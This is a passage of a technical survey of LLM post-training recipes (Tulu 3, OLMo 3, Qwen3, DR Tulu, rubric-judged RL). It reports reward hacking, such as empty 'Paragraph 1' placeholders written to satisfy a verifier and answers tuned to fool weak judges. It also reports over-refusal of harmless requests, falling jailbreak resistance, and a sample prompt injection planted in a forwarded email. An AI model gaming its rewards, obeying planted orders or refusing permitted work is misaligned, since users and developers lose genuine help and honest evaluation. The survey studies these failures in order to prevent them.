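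Meta also rewarded the model for recognizing untrusted content in its chain of thought. In doing so, it accepted the risk that the model may learn to write that it has noticed an attack because those words earn reward. OpenAI avoided this risk by leaving the reasoning ungraded during the RL stage of deliberative alignment.

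## Judged preferences, then verified rewards in Tulu 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Tulu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Meta published few scores for the separate stages of Llama 3, but Ai2 released both scores and weights after every stage of Tulu 3. Ai2 trained the models first with SFT, then with DPO on pairs ranked by a judge, and finally with RL. The RL stage used rewards from verifiers instead of the judge, and Ai2 calls it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

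### The demonstrations

Ai2 used 939,344 prompts for SFT, over a third of them mathematical. Most of the prompts came from public datasets. Ai2 generally kept existing answers if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written them, and had GPT-4o write new answers for the other prompts. To fill gaps in mathematics, coding and instruction following, Ai2 had GPT-4o invent problems, and kept them varied by asking for problems to suit about 250,000 fictional people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks.

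About 111,000 of the prompts, or 12%, concerned safety and other requests that a model should turn down. Some were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, included to discourage needless refusals. Lambert and colleagues tested this data by training the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model without it. The model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its average on the other 11 benchmarks fell by about 0.6 points. The model therefore learned much of its safety behaviour from demonstrations written for that purpose, with little effect on its other skills.

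Ai2 also tried rejection sampling, which had supplied many of Llama 3's demonstrations, but found that the gains were too small to justify the computing it needed. Publicly available models were not good at picking the best answer from the candidates. The method worked much better when the candidates included the original answer, probably because many of the originals came from stronger models than the one being trained.

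### How the judge made the pairs

For each DPO prompt, Ai2 sampled answers from four models in a varied pool. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and Ai2 averaged the four ratings. The answer with the highest average became the preferred answer, and Ai2 picked the rejected answer at random from those with lower averages. The 8B model trained on 271,409 preference pairs and the 70B model on 334,302.

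One subset of 19,444 pairs matched an answer from Tulu 3's own SFT model with one from another model. Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*, a post about the largest version, describes a similar mix of the model's own answers and other models' answers. On the same prompts, DPO gave a better average when the pairs included the SFT model's answers than when all the answers came from other models. The SFT model's answers were on-policy only when DPO began, because Ai2 did not sample new ones as the model changed.

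New prompts also mattered more than extra pairs. When Ai2 expanded a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts, the average barely changed.

The choice of judge made little difference. Ai2 had five models label the same answers to 10,000 prompts and ran DPO on each set of labels. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, and safety scores ranged from 61.6 to 62.8. But all five judges used the same four criteria, none of which was safety, so the experiment can't show how much the criteria matter.

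Ai2 used a version of DPO that divides each answer's change in log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\Delta(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\Delta(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right).$$

As before, $\Delta(y)$ is the change from the reference model. Dividing by length is meant to counter the preference for long answers that people and judges often show. With Ai2's setting of $\beta = 5$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 if the preferred answer gains 0.1 per token and the rejected one loses 0.1 per token.

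In an early comparison, length-normalized DPO raised the SFT model's average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while ordinary DPO and PPO lowered it slightly. Ai2 tried six settings for the length-normalized version, with averages from 46.8 to 57.3, so tuning may explain part of its lead. In a later comparison, PPO scored close to DPO but took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one.

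### How the verifier gives the reward

For RL, Ai2 replaced the reward model with a check that returns one of two values:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

PPO then maximizes the average of $v$ minus a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The prompts were 7,473 GSM8K problems, 7,500 MATH problems and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

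Suppose a problem asks for the price of 14 pens at $3 each. The verifier extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with 42. An answer that ends in 42 earns a reward of 10, and one that ends in 45 earns 0, however good its reasoning. If training has raised the model's log-probability for the correct answer by 20, the 8B model's penalty, with $\beta = 0.05$, subtracts $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, leaving 9. Ai2 also gave a reward of −10 to answers that reached the length limit before finishing.

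Reward hacking can happen even when no judge or reward model scores the answers, because a verifier can check a requirement exactly without checking whether the answer does what the user wanted. In one of Ai2's experiments, a user asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs separated by dividers. The model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, with nothing in them. When Ai2 weakened the KL penalty to 0.01, the model stopped producing meaningful content on prompts of this kind.

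Ai2 also tried adding a reward model's score to the verified reward. This gave noisier results and did worse on GSM8K, so the final recipe leaves the score out. Ai2 did use the judge's preferences indirectly in RL, by initializing PPO's reward-estimating network from a reward model trained on the judged pairs, but the verifier alone determined whether an answer was right.

DPO helped RL in much the same way as a cold start does. RL reached the same training reward from the SFT model as from the DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. Ai2 found that starting from the stronger model usually gave better test results.

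### Which stage produced the gains

The table gives scores in percent after each stage. The safety column is the average of the six tests.

| Model | Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | SFT | 12.4 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| 8B | DPO | 33.5 | 84.3 | 42.0 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| 8B | RL | 34.5 | 87.6 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| 70B | SFT | 26.3 | 91.1 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 94.4 |
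| 70B | DPO | 49.6 | 93.5 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| 70B | RL | 49.8 | 93.5 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| 405B | SFT | 30.4 | 93.6 | 63.4 | 82.4 | 87.7 |
| 405B | DPO | 49.8 | 94.2 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| 405B | RL | 51.4 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

At 8B, DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT, even in mathematics. It added 8 points on GSM8K and 10.5 on MATH. RL then added 3.3 and 1.7, although it trained on problems from the training sets of both benchmarks. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because Ai2 chose the 8B checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval. RL also used the most compute, at about 520 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for SFT and 80 for DPO, excluding data preparation.

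DPO accounts for 21 of the 22 points that the 8B model gained on AlpacaEval after SFT. AlpacaEval may again exaggerate the improvement, because its judge is closely related to the model that labelled the pairs.

DPO had the advantage of coming first, when there was more to gain. Its preferred answers could also come from much larger models, while RL could only reinforce the 8B model's own successes. For the 405B model, which had fewer stronger models to learn from, DPO instead lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RL then raised it by 7.4 in just 75 steps. Ai2 used only MATH problems in that RL run because the model was already close to the ceiling on GSM8K and training on constraints had helped little.

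Ai2 also held back some benchmarks until development was over, to test whether the gains extended to unfamiliar tasks. IFEval-OOD tests 52 kinds of constraint that do not appear in IFEval, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The 8B model scored 17.6% after SFT, 23.9% after DPO and 24.3% after RL. The RL stage trained the model on IFEval-style constraints, and very little of that training transferred. Lambert and colleagues suspect that models with high IFEval scores have generally overfitted to its particular constraints.

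On the held-out mathematics test, DeepMind Mathematics, RL helped more than DPO. DPO's gain fell from 10.5 points on MATH to 0.7, while RL's gain was 2.4, slightly more than on MATH. But the models tended to write in LaTeX, a mathematical typesetting language that the test did not call for. This interfered with both their reasoning and the scoring, so it may have hidden some of the improvement from DPO.

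### Why the safety average fell

Between SFT and the end of RL, the safety average dropped by 7.6 points for the 8B model and 6.1 points for the 70B model. The component test scores show where the drops occurred, and a higher score is better on every test.

| Test | Content | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: RL | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
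| WildGuardTest | Direct and adversarial requests | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 13 kinds of jailbreak | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Harmful requests in jailbreak templates | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | Adversarial prompts, harmful and harmless | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| XSTest | Unsafe prompts and safe lookalikes | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |

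More than half of the 8B model's fall comes from Do-Anything-Now. The model refused about 265 of that benchmark's 300 jailbreak prompts after SFT, 209 after DPO and 186 after RL. Refusals fell less on JailbreakTrigger. The models became easier to jailbreak, and most of the change came with DPO.

Refusal rates on HarmBench fell much less. The 8B model's largest drop there was on misinformation, from 100% to 80%. At the end, it still refused every request in the categories for copyright violations, harassment and illegal activities.

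Only two of the six tests include harmless requests, so the average gives little weight to needless refusals. The XSTest score rose slightly, which could mean fewer needless refusals, but it combines safe and unsafe prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released 8B checkpoints separately on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with matching themes.

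| Checkpoint | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 100% | 45% |
| DPO | 96% | 17% |
| RL | 96% | 16% |

The SFT model had a safety average of 93.1 but refused almost half of these harmless requests. After DPO, the model refused far fewer of them, but it also refused four fewer of every hundred harmful requests. RL changed almost nothing. For direct requests, this looks like an overall improvement. It doesn't make up for the loss on jailbreaks, since a model that has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones should still refuse a harmful request in disguise.

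Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in needless refusals to harmless prompts in Ai2's data that resemble harmful ones. These can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT data already included such prompts and the SFT model still refused 45% of harmless requests. The judge's criteria probably contributed. GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness and for meeting the user's goal, and its honesty guideline gives 3 out of 5 to an answer that declines. Those criteria rightly favour helpful answers to harmless requests, but they could also favour harmful answers to jailbreaks. A polite refusal might average 2 and a fluent, harmful answer 4, so the harmful one would become the preferred answer in the pair. GPT-4o may have scored refusals higher than its instructions required. Running DPO again on the same answers, with safety as a fifth criterion, would test this explanation.

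RL used no safety prompts. The average safety score fell by 1.7 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, but rose by 1.2 at 405B. The 70B model stayed unusually close to its starting point during RL, which may be why its score changed so little. The 405B run used only mathematics data, so its gain could come from the data as well as the model's size.

All six tests count refusals, so a model loses credit for answering a harmful request even when the answer contains nothing dangerous. If some of the new answers resemble OpenAI's safe completions, the drop somewhat overstates the harm. In the model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, Ai2 describes the family as having "limited safety training" and warns that it can produce problematic outputs.

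Tulu 3 resisted jailbreaks best straight after SFT, although some of that resistance was a readiness to refuse. These results fit poorly with the common account that later training makes a model more robust. The later stages rewarded other things, and what the demonstrations had taught was protected only by the constraint keeping the model close to its starting point and whatever safety prompts remained among the DPO pairs.

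### What OLMo 3 changed

Ai2's next recipe kept the order of the stages but used the judge at a different point. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that Ai2 pretrained itself. The Think version writes a long chain of thought before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RL. The Instruct version starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint because, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), this improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

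The Think version's SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning mostly from two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For DPO, Ai2 took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. It assumed the larger model's answer was better and no longer asked a judge to compare them. Tulu 3's method needs a varied pool of models to compare, and few models at the time had open chains of thought.

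When Ai2 fine-tuned the Think SFT model on more of Qwen3 32B's reasoning, its performance got worse. Its performance improved when Ai2 instead used DPO, with the same kind of reasoning as the preferred answers and the small model's poor answers as the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the model had learned nearly all it could from imitation but could still learn from the contrast between good and bad reasoning.

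According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct version's DPO set has about 260,000 pairs and still includes some that a GPT model judged. Ettinger and colleagues found that the judged pairs complemented those that contrast a large model's response with a small model's.

For OLMo 3's RL, Ai2 used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Verifiers rewarded the answers they could check, and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Tulu 3 had no judge-based RL. Ai2 has since relied more heavily on judges in DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports.

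The 7B Think model's scores, averaged over three runs, show a different division of labour from Tulu 3's:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

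DPO again improved open-ended answers more than RL did, and it produced nearly all of the coding gain. But RL now improved instruction following by 12 to 13 points, after DPO had slightly lowered it. The gain on IFBench matters most because that benchmark was designed to test constraints outside the usual training set. In Tulu 3, RL had added only 0.4 points on such constraints at 8B. RL can apparently teach a more general ability to follow constraints, though the two recipes differ in too many ways to show what caused the difference.

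With a judge inside RL, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.5 points, about as much as the 1.0 that Tulu 3's 8B model gained without one. The judged chat prompts were mixed with verifiable tasks, so the scores don't isolate the judge's contribution.

The safety average rose at every stage. One possible reason is that a 32-billion-parameter model handles harmful requests better than one with 0.6 billion, so the preferred answers in OLMo 3's pairs were usually also the safer ones. As with Tulu 3, this average can rise because the model refuses more harmful requests or fewer harmless ones.

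Ai2 also trained the 32B Think model for much longer than it had first planned. The original release had 750 steps of RL, and the updated version, OLMo 3.1, had 2,300. Ettinger and colleagues report that performance was still improving when they ran out of computing power. RL with verifiers may therefore be able to add more than Tulu 3's short final stage showed.

To study RL without SFT or DPO, Ai2 trained the 7B base model directly with RL in a separate series called RL-Zero. It removed RL prompts that overlapped with the pretraining data. Most earlier studies of this kind used base models with undisclosed training data, so RL might only have been bringing out memorized test questions. In some of them, a meaningless reward worked as well as a correct one.

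The RL-Zero models are narrower than Think, and most train on a single area, such as mathematics or code. Any difference in score from Think would therefore reflect the choice of prompts as well as the missing stages. The models also don't show what RL can do without demonstrations, because Ai2 added instructions and reasoning traces to the later part of the base model's pretraining to prepare it for the stages that RL-Zero skips.

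## How a judge supplies the reward, and how it fails

Unlike a verifier, which returns a number, a judge writes text, so a developer who uses one in RL has to choose how to turn its verdict into a reward. The developer also has to choose what goes into the judge's prompt. Ai2's scores for OLMo 3 could not isolate the judge's contribution, but several other recipes from 2025 and 2026 give more detail.

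### Grades, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a single grade. In one experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini grade each answer from 1 to 10, then rescaled the grade to between 0 and 1. This takes one call per answer, but the judge has to decide for itself what makes an answer good, and a grade of 7 doesn't show what was missing.

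A judge can also compare answers in pairs. Moonshot trains Kimi K2 this way on creative writing and open-ended questions, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as the critic and ranks them two at a time. Comparing every pair takes many more judgments than grading each answer, since 16 answers need 16 grades but make 120 pairs. If the reward were simply the share of comparisons an answer wins, the best of 16 poor answers would still score highly. The same is true of single grades under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean.

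K2's SFT stage prepared the critic as well as the assistant, because it included preference data that taught the model to compare answers. During RL, Moonshot kept training the critic on problems that a verifier can check, so that its judgement would improve along with the answers. The critic applies general criteria such as clarity and relevance, human-written criteria for particular kinds of request, and prohibitions aimed at reward hacking. For example, answers may not open with praise for the user or describe how well they meet the request. Moonshot admits that these criteria discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear recommendation, so K2 may overstate its certainty. The report gives no scores for K2 without the critic, so the critic's contribution is unknown.

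A rubric splits the judgement into separate questions. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the judge decides whether each of $k$ criteria is met, which gives verdicts $c_1, \dots, c_k$ of 0 or 1. With weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

or the weights of the criteria met divided by all the weights. A verifier's reward is the special case of one criterion that a program checks. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one grade from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum.

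### One answer through a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours of treating severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) to correct the whole deficit. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause harm.

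GPT-4o wrote a rubric of seven criteria for this question. The table shows four of them in shortened form, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
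| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains what the patient's base deficit indicates | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 2.0/3.0 = 0.67 | 2.0/3.0 = 0.67 |

The cautious answer gives the formula's result and recommends 150 mEq, with little explanation. The dangerous answer shows the calculation neatly, explains the diagnosis and recommends all 780 mEq within four hours, more than five times the safe dose. Both earn 0.67, so GRPO would reinforce them equally, even though the judge applied every criterion correctly. The full rubric would probably score them differently, because two of its other criteria concern the risk of overcorrection.

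*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem as criteria compensating for one another, where an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One solution is to group criteria so that they count only if the answer meets all of them. If the formula and the dose formed such a group, the dangerous answer's reward would fall to 0.33 and the cautious one's would stay at 0.67.

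Weights seem to matter less in practice than this example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. With the full rubrics, it scored 37.2%. Leaving out criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference. The researchers suspect that a language model writing a rubric is bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make.

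### What goes into the judge's prompt

A reasoning model's response includes a chain of thought, and developers disagree about whether to score it. DeepSeek gave R1's helpfulness reward model only the final answer, because that is what the user needs and because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. R1's safety reward model also received the chain of thought, where harmful content can appear even if the final answer is harmless.

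OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the judge during the RL stage of deliberative alignment so that people can still rely on that reasoning to detect bad intentions. This choice was easier for OpenAI than for DeepSeek because OpenAI did not show users o1's raw reasoning.

GRPO reinforces reasoning that leads to highly graded answers, even when the chain of thought is hidden from the judge. But when it is hidden, the reasoning can raise the reward only through its effect on the answer.

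Developers can also give the judge information that the model lacked when it wrote the answer. To measure how much this helps, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested each version on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, single grade | 23.9% |
| RL, single grade with a reference answer | 31.7% |
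| RL, grade guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| RL, the same, with the rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, grade guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by nearly 8 points without any rubric. A rubric based on that reference added another 4. The runs began from a base model, so judge-based RL can work without a cold start. However, the test scores answers against rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics over one trained to imitate experts.

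### Qwen3: a judge among other rewards

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest of them. The first is a cold start on reasoning examples, meant to teach basic patterns of reasoning. Alibaba kept this stage as small and short as it could to avoid limiting what the model could discover in RL. The second stage is RL with verifiers on 3,995 problems. The third is another round of SFT, which adds the ability to answer directly.

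The fourth stage, general RL, covers more than 20 kinds of task, with three sources of reward. Rules check formats and explicit instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model, judges answers against a reference. A reward model trained on human preferences scores answers for which there is no reference. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model in its reasoning mode:

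| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After the second SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| CounterFactQA (questions with false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

General RL helped most with tool use, adding 15 points. SFT had done more than general RL to improve recognition of false premises, and both stages slightly lowered scores in mathematics and programming. Alibaba suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. Because Alibaba mixed the three rewards, the judge's contribution can't be determined from the gains. For instance, a rule can check most of IFEval's instructions,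 so the judge may not have contributed to the improvement there.

### DR Tulu: criteria that change during training

The judge's role is easier to trace in DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations, which no simple verifier can grade. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already post-trained. For the cold start, they fine-tuned it on about 16,000 examples in which GPT-5 planned a search, called the tools and wrote an answer. This SFT was meant to teach these search patterns, so that the model's early attempts in RL would be good enough to learn from.

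Before RL, GPT-4.1 used web search results to write criteria for most of the training questions. At each training step, it then wrote new criteria based on the model's latest answers. Some of these rewarded useful information found in one of the answers, and others penalized bad habits. For example, when the model copied passages word for word from its sources to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion could penalize the copying. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

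Shao and colleagues discarded criteria on which all the answers to a question scored the same, and kept those on which scores varied most. This suits GRPO, because a criterion that adds the same amount to every reward in a group has no effect on the advantages.

| Stage | Average | HealthBench | DeepResearchBench | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 31.9 | 5.9 | 18.2 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
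| SFT | 54.5 | 38.1 | 39.0 | 68.5 | 72.3 |
| 1,000 steps of RL, Qwen3-8B as judge | 58.3 | 39.7 | 39.1 | 69.2 | 85.3 |
| 1,000 steps of RL, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 59.6 | 42.2 | 40.1 | 70.2 | 85.8 |
| Final model | 65.6 | 52.8 | 45.4 | 75.7 | 88.3 |

SFT raised the average by about 23 points and RL by another 11. (Shao and colleagues report an SFT average of 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5.) The final RL run used 27,000 GPU-hours, compared with 136 for SFT, though the SFT figure excludes the compute GPT-5 used on the demonstrations.

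The judge did not have to be stronger than the model being trained. In one run, Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the criteria and judged the answers, and the average score across four benchmarks still rose by almost 4 points. But nearly all of that gain came from ScholarQA-CS2, which tests summaries of scientific literature and counts citations in the score. Scores on the other three rose by less than 2 points each.

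The criteria also affected the results. With one general rubric for every question, 500 steps of RL left the average almost unchanged, raising ScholarQA-CS2 by 7 points and lowering the other three scores. Criteria written from search results for each question added 2 points to the average. Updating them during training raised it by as much as 2 more points in a longer run.

All four benchmarks use rubrics, so they resemble the reward. A somewhat more independent test used short factual questions, which the RL stage did not include. SFT raised the average on these questions from 47.5% to 58.0%, and RL then raised it to 61.3%.

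### Training the judge as well as the model

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, gave the judge its own cold start. Their model must handle documents that mix legitimate instructions with malicious ones planted by an attacker. In one example, a user asks for an email to a vendor about meeting dates. The forwarded thread contains a colleague's request to attach the vendor agreement and a planted order to ignore everything else and give the antonym of "love". The model should attach the agreement and disregard the planted order, so it can't simply obey or ignore every instruction in the thread.

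The training data labels each instruction as beneficial or harmful, so the judge only has to decide whether the response followed it. This is a much narrower question than whether the response is good or safe. Leaving aside a bonus for structure, the reward is

$$R(y) = \sum_{e \in B} J(e,y) - \lambda \sum_{e \in H} J(e,y),$$

where $B$ and $H$ are the sets of beneficial and harmful instructions, and $J(e,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that response $y$ followed instruction $e$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$, the value used for the smaller of the two models tested. An email with the agreement attached and no antonym earns 1. Obeying both instructions earns 0, and so does ignoring both. A response that only gives the antonym earns −1.

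The judge first went through SFT on correct responses and three kinds of faulty ones, which ignored both planted and legitimate instructions, obeyed only the planted ones, or obeyed both. RL then rewarded it for correct verdicts. For the main model's SFT stage, GPT-5.4 wrote reasoning that demonstrated how to find each instruction, classify it and act accordingly. For Qwen3-4B, the whole procedure raised the share of harmful instructions rejected from 67.2% to 91.2%, and the share of beneficial ones followed from 72.5% to 89.5%.

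Shi and colleagues also varied the ratio of SFT to RL. The main model learned the structure of the task from SFT alone but did not become reliably safe, and training collapsed with RL alone. The best mixture for the main model was 20% SFT and 80% RL, while the judge did better with more SFT. Removing the judge's signal from the reward reduced safety more than removing any other part.

These results fit the common account unusually well, but the evidence of robustness is limited because the attacks came from a fixed catalogue. Shi and colleagues warn that an attacker who targets the trained judge might do better. Variety in the training documents also mattered. A version trained only on emails rejected about 92% of the harmful instructions in other emails, but only 82% in the three other kinds of document.

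### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a model learns to exploit its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three rejected it.

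With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model did best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

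The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed it had made a point it never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The bicarbonate rubric could lead to the first kind. In full, its criterion about steps requires the answer to show the calculation *before* noting the smaller, safer dose, and a careless judge could credit the dangerous answer for the calculation alone.

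A better judge does not help if the rubric leaves out what matters. After the new model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel of three models chose its answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the new answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

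About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to faults it should avoid. The answers accordingly grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The rubric itself rewarded the model for adding material, although researchers often attribute long answers to judges that give higher scores for length. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not train another model on rubrics with more weight on mistakes. The panel may also miss the same problems as the judges, and people did not make the overall comparison.

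These findings also cast some doubt on the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In that paper, GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in these findings, both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond is harder to explain that way because the benchmark is multiple-choice.

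A real judge may have many biases at once, so it can be hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, which let them reproduce the hacking and find when in training it began. Judges that compare answers can also favour whichever comes first, a bias DeepSeek guarded against when it labelled pairs for R1.

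### Better rubrics and steadier judges

Some remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before RL begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. This is risky if an essential criterion can be omitted. Without the criterion about dose, for example, the dangerous bicarbonate answer would score 1.0 and the cautious one 0.5.

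For K2's instruction-following tasks, Moonshot uses programs to check requirements such as length and a judge only for those that need interpretation. It also checks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. To reduce the incentive to pad answers, Moonshot sets a token limit for each type of task and penalizes answers that exceed it.

Developers also need to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising. DeepSeek had no such signal for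 R1 and limited its preference rewards to 400 steps.

Judges can also change their verdicts when a developer rewords the rubric. Lim, Choi and Kim (*Reliable to Expressive*, ICML 2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter safety judge to be more consistent and tested it on one set of human-labelled examples with three different rubrics. When they trained the judge on a single fixed rubric, its accuracy varied by 1.44 points across the three. Adding rubrics written for individual examples widened the spread to 3.60 points, apparently because those rubrics were noisier. Starting with the fixed rubric and gradually introducing the others narrowed the spread to 0.76 points, with accuracy between 94.1% and 94.9%.

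The curriculum solves the problem of wording better than the problem of exploitation. The test examples did not change in response to the judge's decisions, but a model in RL learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. A judge with 94% accuracy still makes errors that the model can exploit.

### Does a cold start protect the judge?

A cold start could improve the judge's accuracy as well as the model's answers. Judges are likely to be most accurate on answers like those their developers tested them on, and SFT can make the model's first answers resemble those. A penalty for drifting from the SFT model might then keep later answers similar.

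The results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this protection is weak. Alibaba had already post-trained their starting model, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria for that model's answers. RL training still led the model to exploit the judge's errors, and the rate was much the same for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Many of the wrong credits went to ordinary, fluent medical answers that met only half of a criterion.

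DR Tulu indirectly supports a cold start. RL without SFT improved Qwen3-8B greatly, but the result was worse than RL after SFT on just 5% of the demonstrations. That could be because the judge graded the SFT model's answers more accurately, or because the model could already search. Shao and colleagues did not compare the judge's errors in the two runs.

If the same judge filters the demonstrations and supplies the reward, as in deliberative alignment, the cold start can teach the model the judge's mistakes. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for AI agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also uses one small judge for both.

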